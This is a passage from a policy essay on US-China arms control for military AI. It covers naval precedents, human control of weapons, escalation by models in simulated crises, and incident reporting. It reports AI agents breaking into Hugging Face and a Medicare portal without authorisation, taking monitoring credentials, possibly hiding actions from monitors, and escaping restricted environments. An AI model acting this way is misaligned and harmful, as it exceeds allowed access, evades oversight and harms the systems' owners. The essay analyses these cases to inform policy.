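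The Incidents at Sea Agreement had all four advantages, so we can't tell from it alone which ones mattered. American and Chinese negotiators copied many of its precise rules and its annual meetings, but the two sides did not share the same interest in letting each other's ships pass safely, and the results were much worse. Precision and regular meetings seem to help governments that already want to avoid a collision, but to do little for one that finds the risk useful.

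Shared interests may also make it easier to leave an agreement to working-level officials. Soviet and American leaders could leave the reviews to their admirals because neither capital wanted to use incidents at sea for political effect. The officials in charge still made some difference. The 1980 review took place because a legal adviser argued for it when several of his superiors were ready to postpone it. The article for the U.S. Naval Institute suggests that a naval agreement with China would be sturdier if the two presidents backed it, because Beijing can easily suspend an agreement between defence ministries. The most durable arrangement may therefore be one run by specialists with their leaders' authorisation.

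These four well-known cases come from different periods, and other agreements might give a different picture, but they offer some guidance about the commitments of 2024 to 2026. The promises about human control of weapons resemble the cyber pledge in that an outsider can't easily detect a breach. The planned AI incident channel could come to resemble either the naval reviews or the unanswered defence link, depending on whether specialists use it routinely between crises.

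### How far the cases apply to software

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has many civilian uses, that private companies develop much of it, and that it is hard to detect and changes quickly. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because the failure shows which methods will not work for AI.

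The naval rules depended on both sides seeing the same event. When two ships collided, each navy knew whose ships they were, so the annual review could concentrate on the cause. After an AI agent breaks into a network, the victim may not know for weeks which model was responsible, who was running it, or whether anyone had ordered the attack. Of the four cases, the cyber pledge is the most similar to AI in this respect, and it had the least lasting effect.

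Private companies also make AI pledges harder to carry out. An admiral could order his captains to keep their distance, but neither the U.S. Treasury nor China's trade officials command the engineers who run frontier models. A pledge limited to government systems would not cover those companies' models, just as the naval rules did not cover China's fishing boats.

The Joint Verification Experiment, a Cold War precedent, addresses detection more directly. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured an explosion at each, to find out whether their instruments could support a treaty. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, recommend the experiment as a model for checking commitments on AI, probably by tracking the use of computing power. American and Chinese engineers could similarly try to identify a staged incident on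 a test network, using only the records each government would be willing to share. They would learn whether those records were good enough before either government had to rely on them.

The 1972 rules have also lasted because ships still manoeuvre in much the same way. Rules for AI models would become outdated much sooner, so specialists would have to meet more often than the admirals did and be free to change them without waiting for a summit.

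## Whether people stay in control of military decisions

The promises made in 2024 and 2026 about human control of weapons bind the U.S. and Chinese armed forces, which are both trying to act faster. The value of these promises depends on what an officer can still do between a machine's warning and the launch of a weapon.

### An encounter in the Taiwan Strait

In VOA's report on the Shenzhen understanding, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he says. The example below is invented, and its numbers are only illustrative.

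An American destroyer is sailing through the Taiwan Strait during a tense week. A Chinese surveillance drone nine kilometres away loses its radio link, and its software turns it back towards its own ship, on a course that passes over the destroyer. At 180 kilometres an hour, it will reach the destroyer in three minutes. An AI system on the destroyer tracks the drone for one minute, labels it hostile and recommends shooting it down. The crew can be sure of hitting it only before it comes within two kilometres, so the captain has 80 seconds to decide.

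In that time the captain can radio the Chinese ship, but can't consult Washington or wait for a slow reply. AI can also give the captain more time to think by spotting the drone sooner. That time is lost if a navy uses faster detection to fire sooner, as it may be tempted to do when it expects its rival to do the same.

The captain also has to decide how far to trust the system's alarms. Suppose it flags 95 percent of real attacks and 2 percent of harmless approaches. In peacetime, perhaps one close approach in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 approaches, the system would then flag 95 of the 100 attacks and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless flights. Fewer than 5 percent of its alarms would be real, and a captain who relied on them because the system is "95 percent accurate" would make a serious mistake. If war seems near and one approach in 20 is an attack, 71 percent of the alarms would be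 real. The right response to an alarm can therefore depend on a political judgement about how likely an attack is, which the system's accuracy figures leave out.

Crews have made such mistakes with much simpler systems. American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. But people also make mistakes when the system is right. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard after crew members reported that it was descending towards them, although the ship's computer showed it climbing.

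Suppose the captain holds fire but accepts the system's milder suggestion, to jam the drone and aim the fire-control radar at it. Software on the Chinese ship classifies the radar signal as preparation for an attack and launches six more drones. The destroyer's system then detects a swarm and recommends firing at all of them. Both systems have worked as designed, and neither captain has chosen to fight. Something similar happened on American stock markets in May 2010, when automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index down by nearly 1,000 points within minutes. The futures exchange helped stop the fall by halting trading for five seconds, but no authority over both navies could impose a similar pause.

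In Tsinghua CISS's collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University describes how a local clash like this could spread. In a theatre-wide operation, AI that combines intelligence and assigns weapons could move faster than commanders, or "seduce" them into escalating. The fear that AI could expose a country's nuclear missiles would add to the danger. Dong Ting of CISS also points to public pressure. Anyone could make a convincing video of a burning ship in minutes, but experts might need days to show it was fake, and few leaders could ask an angry public to wait that long.

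### Three degrees of human control

Military writers usually distinguish three roles for people. A human "in the loop" approves each action. A human "on the loop" lets a system act by itself but supervises it and can stop it. In the third role, people set rules in advance, such as an area, a time limit and a list of permitted targets, and the machine acts by itself within those rules.

| Human role | In the strait | Would it satisfy the 2024 nuclear statement? | Would it satisfy the 2026 Shenzhen understanding? |
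|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | The captain orders every shot | Yes, if the human is free to refuse | Yes |
| Supervises and can intervene | The ship fires unless the captain stops it | Probably not, since a launch could happen because nobody acted in time | Probably, if watching counts as being "involved" |
| Only sets the rules | The captain switches on automatic defence before entering the strait | No | Possibly, if approving the whole operation is enough |

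The nuclear statement is the stricter of the two, but it does not address false warnings from AI systems. A president who alone can order a launch still formally controls the decision when a faulty system has reported incoming missiles. Qi writes that AI is "embedded" at many places in command systems, so barring it from ordering a launch deals with only part of the danger.

Bessent gave a third version of the Shenzhen understanding in the interview quoted earlier, saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", The Straits Times reports. The Chinese account was vaguer. Xinhua said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz, points out that China's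 foreign ministry did not mention limits on any military system. It also raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike.

The meaning of "major" is also unclear. Shooting down one drone would ordinarily count as a minor action, but it could start a war. The two governments have not said whether the word covers defensive fire, a cyberattack on a port or a hundred small strikes ordered one at a time. They have also not said who decides whether an action is major, or when. The captain in the strait would have to decide within the same 80 seconds.

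People can have little control even when they approve each action. An officer who has to decide on 240 strikes in two hours has 30 seconds for each, hardly enough to look at the evidence. Human control requires that the officer has enough time, can see why the machine selected a target, and will not be punished for saying no.

### American rules and the push for autonomy

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. Some weapons are exempt from that review, including supervised systems that defend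 a ship against a sudden mass attack. The destroyer in the example would use roughly this kind of system.

The directive regulates autonomous weapons but does not prohibit any particular one, as a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense when the 2023 version appeared. According to DefenseScoop, it excludes cyber weapons because officials thought other policies covered them. Those policies may be adequate, but Chinese officials could not learn from the directive whether a human must approve an AI-driven attack on a Chinese network.

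American policy moved towards greater autonomy in 2026. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, and *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon took unprecedented coercive measures against the company. In April the military revised its doctrine for choosing targets. Bloomberg obtained the unpublished text, which envisages a move from systems in which a human starts each action (the first row of the table) to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (the second row), according to its report in NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

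The new doctrine also raises the possibility of "completely autonomous systems", citing the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI, though it warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Both may be accurate, since the Pentagon was describing present practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. But the Pentagon did not define "critical" in its reply, just as Bessent did not define "major" in his.

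In June Trump ordered a revision of the directive. His memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline fell on 3 September, and no new public text has come to light. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to ask how he would protect American troops and allies if a rushed revision shortened testing or weakened commanders' judgement. The memorandum keeps commanders personally accountable, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). Accountability gives commanders a reason to be careful, but it doesn't give them more time to decide when a system acts first.

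On 30 September Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robotic weapons through the armed forces. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that he wants exercises, and combat where possible, to show which systems deserve rapid expansion. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the command as still a concept, due by 1 October 2027. Its commander would need Senate confirmation, and its budget powers might need a new law. Two months after the announcement, an internal memo set deadlines for the command, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that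 these include a plan for choosing a commander by early January, but that support in Congress looked doubtful.

The best evidence of what happens inside American programmes comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the GAO's October review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The GAO surveyed one official from each of the ten. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use, and the second degree of human control depends on that monitoring. The office that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten posts. Most teams had at least begun to follow the principles. The sample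 was small, and some projects were at an early stage.

Congress may tighten the rules. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would require operators to be able to intervene in or stop an autonomous system, and would require records of how the system chose its targets. The draft would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but would not stop it from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, which a separate Senate bill proposed to ban. According to Liang, the House version defers more to the Pentagon, and it is uncertain whether the Senate's rules will become law.

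### China's pursuit of faster decisions

Liao says China's army wants to make decisions faster. This is part of what the army calls "intelligentized" warfare. Qi, writing from a Chinese point of view, says Xi has repeatedly told the armed forces to speed up the shift to this kind of warfare, as part of a plan to modernise them by 2035.

Reuters reported in October 2025 that a team at Xi'an Technological University said its system, built on a DeepSeek model, had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The team said human planners would have needed 48 hours. This is the university's account of its own work, and it does not establish whether commanders use the system or whether its assessments are any good.

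China has published less than the United States about what commanders may delegate to machines. Qi's example of American restraint is Directive 3000.09, an order that binds the armed forces, while his Chinese examples are position papers and diplomatic initiatives. China may have similar orders that it keeps secret. It also seems to define forbidden weapons narrowly. A paper it gave to UN negotiators in 2022 described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as, among other things, impossible to stop once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, and the description would not cover a drone swarm that its operators could shut off.

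The Communist Party has its own reason to keep people in charge. It insists on political control of the army and would not want software to decide when China goes to war. Chinese defence writers have also worried in print that AI is unreliable and easy to deceive. These concerns probably make Beijing sincere about keeping people in control of the largest decisions, but they are a weaker reason to do so for drones in the Taiwan Strait, where speed matters most.

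Each military cites the other to justify its haste. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that some American defence leaders think the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Qi fears that both countries will "win the race but lose security". He thinks this is worse than an ordinary security dilemma because both countries want AI to shift the military balance in their favour as well as to protect them.

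### What the two governments have signed

The same reluctance appears in multilateral texts on military AI. The United States and China both endorsed the call to action from the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the text, but neither the United States nor China did. China also did not join the political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023.

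Their votes at the United Nations show a similar pattern. In 2023 the United States supported the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, and China abstained. In December 2025 the Assembly urged negotiators to finish the elements of an international agreement on such weapons. More than 150 states voted in favour, China abstained again, and the United States voted against.

None of these texts was binding, so neither government avoided a legal duty by refusing them. Washington has become less willing to endorse even general principles, in line with Trump's opposition to global regulation. Beijing calls for UN rules on military AI but has usually withheld support when other states drafted them. The Shenzhen understanding came nine months after both governments declined to sign in A Coruña. They may prefer a promise to each other because they can choose the wording or, as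 with the Shenzhen understanding, leave it unwritten.

### Language models in simulated crises

Neither country is known to let a language model decide when to fight, but both are testing such models as planning aids. Researchers have therefore studied what the models recommend in a crisis.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

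At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to give way or withdraw, and they responded to threats with counter-escalation more often than with concessions. In 86 percent of the games, an accident made an action more severe than the model had chosen. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a fixed end but far more aggressive in games with a known deadline.

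These figures don't show that AI would start a nuclear war in 95 percent of real crises. There were only 21 games, and they began with nuclear powers already in confrontation. No people played the same games, so the results can't show that the models were more warlike than human leaders would have been. Reid Pauly's 2018 study of Cold War wargames found that American officials were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, which suggests a difference between people and the models, but his players faced other scenarios. The models also acted as heads of state, while a military would be more likely to use one as an adviser.

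Benjamin Jensen and colleagues tested advice more directly in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), a CSIS study that gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama models from Meta gave significantly more escalatory advice than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also tended to recommend less escalation when advising China or Russia than when advising the United States or Britain. Two commanders in the same crisis could therefore get different advice depending on which model they used or which country they served. Because the scenarios offered fixed choices, the results are better evidence of a model's leanings than of how it would behave in a crisis that develops over several days.

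The main comparison with human players dates from 2024, when Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional U.S.-China crisis to 214 national security experts and to models of that time. The experts and models agreed on much, but the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. An earlier study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that all five models it tested were prone to escalate in ways that were hard to predict. Developers have since replaced every model used in these experiments and in Payne's. The newest models may not escalate at the same rate, but a military that wants to use one should have to show this in tests with human players and realistic deadlines.

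### Widening and deepening the nuclear principle

Sun Chenghao proposes starting with nuclear weapons, the only subject on which both governments have put a principle of human control in writing. He would extend the 2024 principle to other nuclear states and other strategic weapons, and develop it into rules for each step of a nuclear decision.

Adding Britain and France would be easy but would change little, because in 2022 they joined the United States in promising to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. Adding Russia would matter more, because the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on a launch order if a nuclear strike killed the leadership. Trump, Xi and Putin signed a written statement on nuclear risk reduction in Shenzhen, which could give them a place for a sentence on human control if they wanted one.

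Extending the principle to other strategic weapons would be harder. As Sun accepts, experts would first have to agree on which weapons count as strategic. The term could include cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, conventional missiles that threaten nuclear forces, and anti-satellite weapons. Military officers also want speed in all of these.

His plan to deepen the principle addresses the gap in the 2024 statement because it would cover the information leaders receive. The rules in this table illustrate what such an agreement might contain.

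| Step | Possible rule | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of an attack | Human analysts confirm an AI alarm with a separate sensor before leaders act on it | Very little, because the software runs in closed command posts |
| Advice to leaders | The system shows its evidence and at least one innocent explanation | Almost nothing, except what officers explain in talks |
| Order to launch | Only named people may give it | Published law and doctrine, but not secret practice |
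| Carrying out the order | A weapon may not change its target without a new human order | Perhaps some features of the weapon, but not its latest software |

Neither government could verify that the other was following most of these rules. An inspector who saw a human approve every launch in an exercise could not know whether officers would switch to automatic control in a war. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) shows that the problem already exists with ordinary weapons, some of which are capable of full autonomy but count as semi-autonomous only because policy restricts how operators use them. An outside observer would see no difference between a restricted weapon and an unrestricted one.

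Sun concedes that verification and distrust are obstacles, and proposes that the two countries build on the shared principle before attempting technical cooperation between their armed forces. This is realistic for the launch order, because each leader has a strong interest in keeping control of that decision even if the rival cheats. A public American law against AI launch decisions, such as the Senate's draft, would add some assurance, because Congress and the courts could impose consequences for a breach. China has no comparable outside check on its military.

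Rules are needed more for warning systems, where self-interest offers less protection. The Pentagon says China is developing the ability to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before they are hit, as the United States already can. A government with only minutes to decide has reason to let AI speed up the analysis, but it cannot show its rival that analysts still check the result. Qi proposes a channel used only to establish whether an alarming AI anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading". Officials could use it without revealing their software, but it would help only if someone answered in time.

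## Whether AI accidents can be reported, explained and stopped

An officer can ask a rival whether an AI anomaly is an attack, but the rival may not know. In 2026, AI agents that American companies were testing or using internally broke into outside computer systems without authorisation. In the two cases with the fullest public record, OpenAI took about ten days in one case and almost three months in the other to tell the systems' owners that its agents were responsible.

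### The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins

Between 11 and 13 July, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and copied four private collections of software, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. Its staff linked the alert to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company admitted its part the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

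For those five days the break-in looked like a crime or an act of espionage. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, later said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026), but by then he had the records and knew who had been running it. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing might have traced the intrusion to American servers and suspected an intelligence agency. Washington could not have explained what had really happened before 20 July, because OpenAI did not yet know.

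The Australian case was smaller but took much longer to come to light. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government gave to parliament in November.

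| Stage | Dates in 2026 (Australian time) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the Medicare agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| From the prime minister's office to the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

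OpenAI discovered the break-in while reviewing billions of past runs by its agents. It emailed a public address for security tips, where nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. Australian agencies had noticed nothing, according to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*. Even after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public, press accounts differed by a month on the date. National Herald gave 18 July, while Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* gave 18 June, which matches the documents after adjusting for the time difference.

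SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that, according to Albanese, investigators did not believe the agent had reached any personal information. Australia, a close American ally, accepted that OpenAI had not intended the break-in, although it planned an inquiry that would consider criminal charges. A rival that had spotted the agent in June would have had 83 days to form its own view. By then, an email from an American company saying that its software had acted alone could easily have looked like a cover story.

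Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### From a company's alarm to a foreign government

Before one government can warn another, a company has to detect and report the accident, and officials have to decide that it is serious enough to share. They then send a message, and experts on both sides work out what happened. The United States and China have each built parts of this process, mostly for other purposes.

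| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| A company detects the accident | Companies do their own monitoring | National guidance calls for safety checks during training but does not bind developers |
| The company tells its government | California requires reports of critical AI safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. No federal law sets a similar duty | Network operators must report serious cyber incidents, usually within one to four hours. The rules cover networks, not AI accidents as such |
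| Officials apply a threshold | None published for warnings to China | Grades of severity for cyber incidents, but none published for warnings to the United States |
| Officials send the message | Channel agreed in September, with no announcement that it is open | The same |
| Experts follow up | CAISI tests models and could assist, but the two countries have published no procedure | State-backed AI safety researchers could assist, but the same gap exists |

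Detection failed at OpenAI even though its staff had seen several warning signs. In late May, an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the on-call staff decided that the test could continue. The staff who handled a related fault in early July did not know what the internal team had seen. Axios reports that agents also gained access to 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its monitoring tool. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, separately found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. A company could therefore comply with a strict reporting law and still leave accidents unreported because it had not detected them.

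The laws also leave gaps. California's definition of a critical incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so it might not cover a break-in that hurt nobody. The state is allowed but not required to pass reports to the federal government. A 2022 federal law required regulators to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the operator, as the victim, may not know that an AI agent was involved. China's deadlines are much shorter, but they also apply mainly to whoever runs the affected network, so they would probably help Beijing more when a foreign agent broke into a Chinese system than when a Chinese agent broke into a foreign one.

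The threshold is the hardest part to negotiate. In VOA's report on the channel, Paul Triolo suggests a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

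Triolo's trigger would have covered both the Hugging Face and the Medicare break-ins if the victims had been Chinese, while Chan's would probably have covered neither. A low threshold could produce many messages, given how many organisations OpenAI alone has had to contact. Frequent messages would keep officials on both sides practised, but they might miss an urgent warning among trivial ones. With a high threshold, the line might go unused for years. Sisson's categories help officials decide which experts to call, but it may be unclear which category applies in the first hours of an incident.

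Damage is also a poor guide to how a government will react. Australia's Medicare agency rated the impact of the break-in "low", but nine days after OpenAI's email the matter had reached the prime minister, who told OpenAI's chief executive of his "extreme concern". Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes a different test, in which one country warns the other when an autonomous system does something that could be mistaken for an attack. This test suits the channel's purpose better. Officials could telephone at once about anything that could be misread and send the minor cases in a monthly list, which would also keep the line in use.

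Technical staff would have to receive the message and understand it. Triolo thinks they could work in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. The Medicare case suggests that they would need time as well as skill. Australian officials did not clearly understand what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, 12 days after its email. The Record notes that the two companies in the Hugging Face case gave materially different first accounts of how the agents had got in, even though they were cooperating. American and Chinese experts would have to resolve such differences while suspecting each other of lying.

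### What silence tells the other side: an illustrative example

Suppose an AI agent disrupts a hospital in country B, and investigators trace it to country A. Before hearing from A, B puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 30 percent and of an accident at 70 percent. A warns B promptly in 80 percent of accidents. It sends the same warning in 20 percent of attacks, to pass them off as accidents. All these numbers are illustrative.

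Bayes' rule shows how B should revise its estimate. The chance of an attack after a warning is the chance that an attack happens and A warns, divided by the total chance that A warns:

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.06 / 0.62, or about 10 percent.

If no warning comes, the same rule gives:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63 percent.

Out of 100 such cases, 70 are accidents and 30 are attacks. A sends 62 warnings, 56 about accidents and six about attacks. It stays silent in the other 38 cases, 14 of them accidents and 24 attacks.

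The warning is informative only because an innocent government is more likely to send it than an attacker is. If attackers also warned in 80 percent of cases, the chance of an attack after a warning would be 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.56), or 30 percent, the same as before the warning. It would also be 30 percent if no warning came. An attacker can easily send a message that says only "this was an accident," so B should give more weight to a warning that includes facts B can check, or that arrives before B has noticed the damage.

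Now suppose the two countries have opened a channel but A never uses it, because its companies take weeks to discover their own accidents. A's silence then carries no information, and the correct estimate of the chance of an attack is still 30 percent. But if B believes that A reports four out of five accidents, it will put that chance at 63 percent every time. Without a channel, B would have had no reason to treat A's silence as evidence.

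The damage depends on how ready B is to retaliate. The table shows how many of the 70 accidents would lead B to retaliate against an innocent country.

| Situation | B retaliates if it thinks an attack is at least 50% likely | B retaliates if it thinks an attack is at least 25% likely |
|---|---|---|
| No channel | 0 | 70 |
| A working channel | 14 | 14 |
| A channel that B trusts but A never uses | 70 | 70 |

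A working channel helps a great deal if B is quick to retaliate. If B is patient, even a working channel adds 14 mistakes, because B grows suspicious when an honest warning fails to arrive. An unused channel that B trusts is never better than no channel, and it is much worse if B is patient.

The two governments could reduce this danger by telling each other what their companies can and can't detect, so that neither expects warnings the other can't give. They could also let an official in B who has found an unfamiliar agent ask A whether it belongs to anyone there. A could honestly answer "we don't know yet", which would keep B from treating silence as a sign of guilt. This answer helps only for a limited time, and only if someone answers the phone, which Chinese officials have not always done in past crises.

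### What a warning gives away

A warning reveals that a company lost control of a system, and it usually reveals something about what the system can do. From an American message about the July break-in, Beijing would have learned that OpenAI had an unreleased model able to defeat the defences of a major technology company. The message would also have suggested that OpenAI's own network was badly exposed that week. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when tension is high, but that its survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

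Software flaws make this problem worse. While testing its own defences in the autumn, OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used by much popular web software. Brotli's developers released repaired versions before OpenAI told the public. If an agent had used such a flaw in an accident, an early warning with full details would have given Chinese hackers a way into computers around the world, while a warning without those details would have left Chinese victims unable to protect themselves. Americans also worry because Chinese rules require makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them.

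The first message would need to say that an agent had escaped, which systems it had reached, whether anyone had stopped it and whom to call, but it could leave out the method. The engineers who maintain the faulty software could repair it before the two governments discussed the details. OpenAI sent Australia roughly this kind of message by email. It described the files the agent could reach, said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing.

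Publicity is a separate risk. When OpenAI disclosed six foreign incidents on 18 September, Australian staff worried that it would announce the Medicare break-in before their government was ready, and the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. OpenAI had said it would disclose an incident within six business days if the case was ready, or 12 if it needed a minor investigation. It took much longer in the Medicare case, but even those targets are too slow for a crisis that unfolds within hours. A company might also publicly describe an accident a week after a government had confidentially warned Beijing or Washington about it, so the two governments would have to agree on what companies may say.

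### Who can order a halt

Companies stopped their own work several times in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after the July escape and moved resources into safety. At the end of August, Anthropic said that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI stopped again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

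The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments, and they found several ways out, including a route to the live internet. The company fixed the flaws and restarted training on 1 October but did not announce the restart until 23 October, so a foreign government that relied on public statements could have believed for three weeks that the pause was still in force. The government would also have had no independent confirmation that the repairs worked, since METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes to the weaknesses they had found earlier, The Straits Times reports.

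These pauses show that stopping is technically possible and that a leading company can survive it. They are weaker evidence that companies would stop for the sake of another country. OpenAI's agents had taken control of part of its own cloud systems, so it had a strong reason to intervene. It also decided alone when to pause and resume, and its competitors could continue. A company whose agents were harming only people abroad would have less reason to stop them quickly.

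Governments have fewer ways to force a halt. No U.S. federal statute expressly allows an agency to stop a training run. A president could try emergency powers such as the Defense Production Act, which Joe Biden used in 2023 to demand reports on large training runs, but a company could challenge a halt in court. The Trump administration's June 2026 order and memorandum on AI security rely on cooperation with companies and on evaluations of frontier models, according to Xiao. State officials can investigate afterwards, as Alabama's attorney general did when his office subpoenaed OpenAI in August.

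China's regulators can order a company to suspend a public AI service, but their rules as written would not cover an internal research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. But Beijing rarely needs a precise rule to intervene. In November 2020, regulators stopped the record share sale of Ant Group, a financial company, two days before trading was due to begin. A Chinese AI developer would probably comply if the internet regulator telephoned and told it to stop.

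A Chinese official who received an American request to stop an agent could probably act quickly, provided someone had identified the developer. An American official who received a Chinese request might have to persuade a company. In most accidents the company would agree, since it would also want to regain control of its agents. The difference between the two countries would matter more if the company disputed the evidence, or if stopping the agent meant closing a service that millions of people use.

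### Agents that run on open models

Neither government can shut down every copy of a model once people have downloaded it. OpenAI says that many models from other developers, including open ones, will soon be as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face. If a customer in a third country set up an agent with a Chinese open-weight model and it damaged an American hospital, Beijing might know no more about it than Washington did. Beijing's silence would not show that it was hiding something, but American officials might still suspect China because the model was Chinese.

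Investigators in such a case would look for the computers running the agent rather than for the model's developer. A hosting company can cut off a customer's machines within minutes, and its government can usually order it to. Both governments could help by keeping an up-to-date list of contacts at the large cloud companies. These measures would not stop someone who ran the agent on private hardware.

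Open models can also help with the response to an accident. When Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading closed models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because it contained attack commands. The team instead used an open-weight model on its own machines, the Chinese model from Z.ai that Xiao cites as evidence for cooperation. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters. Incident investigators in both countries would need similar access in advance, because they could not wait for a company's approval during an emergency.

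### Is loss of control a shared enough fear?

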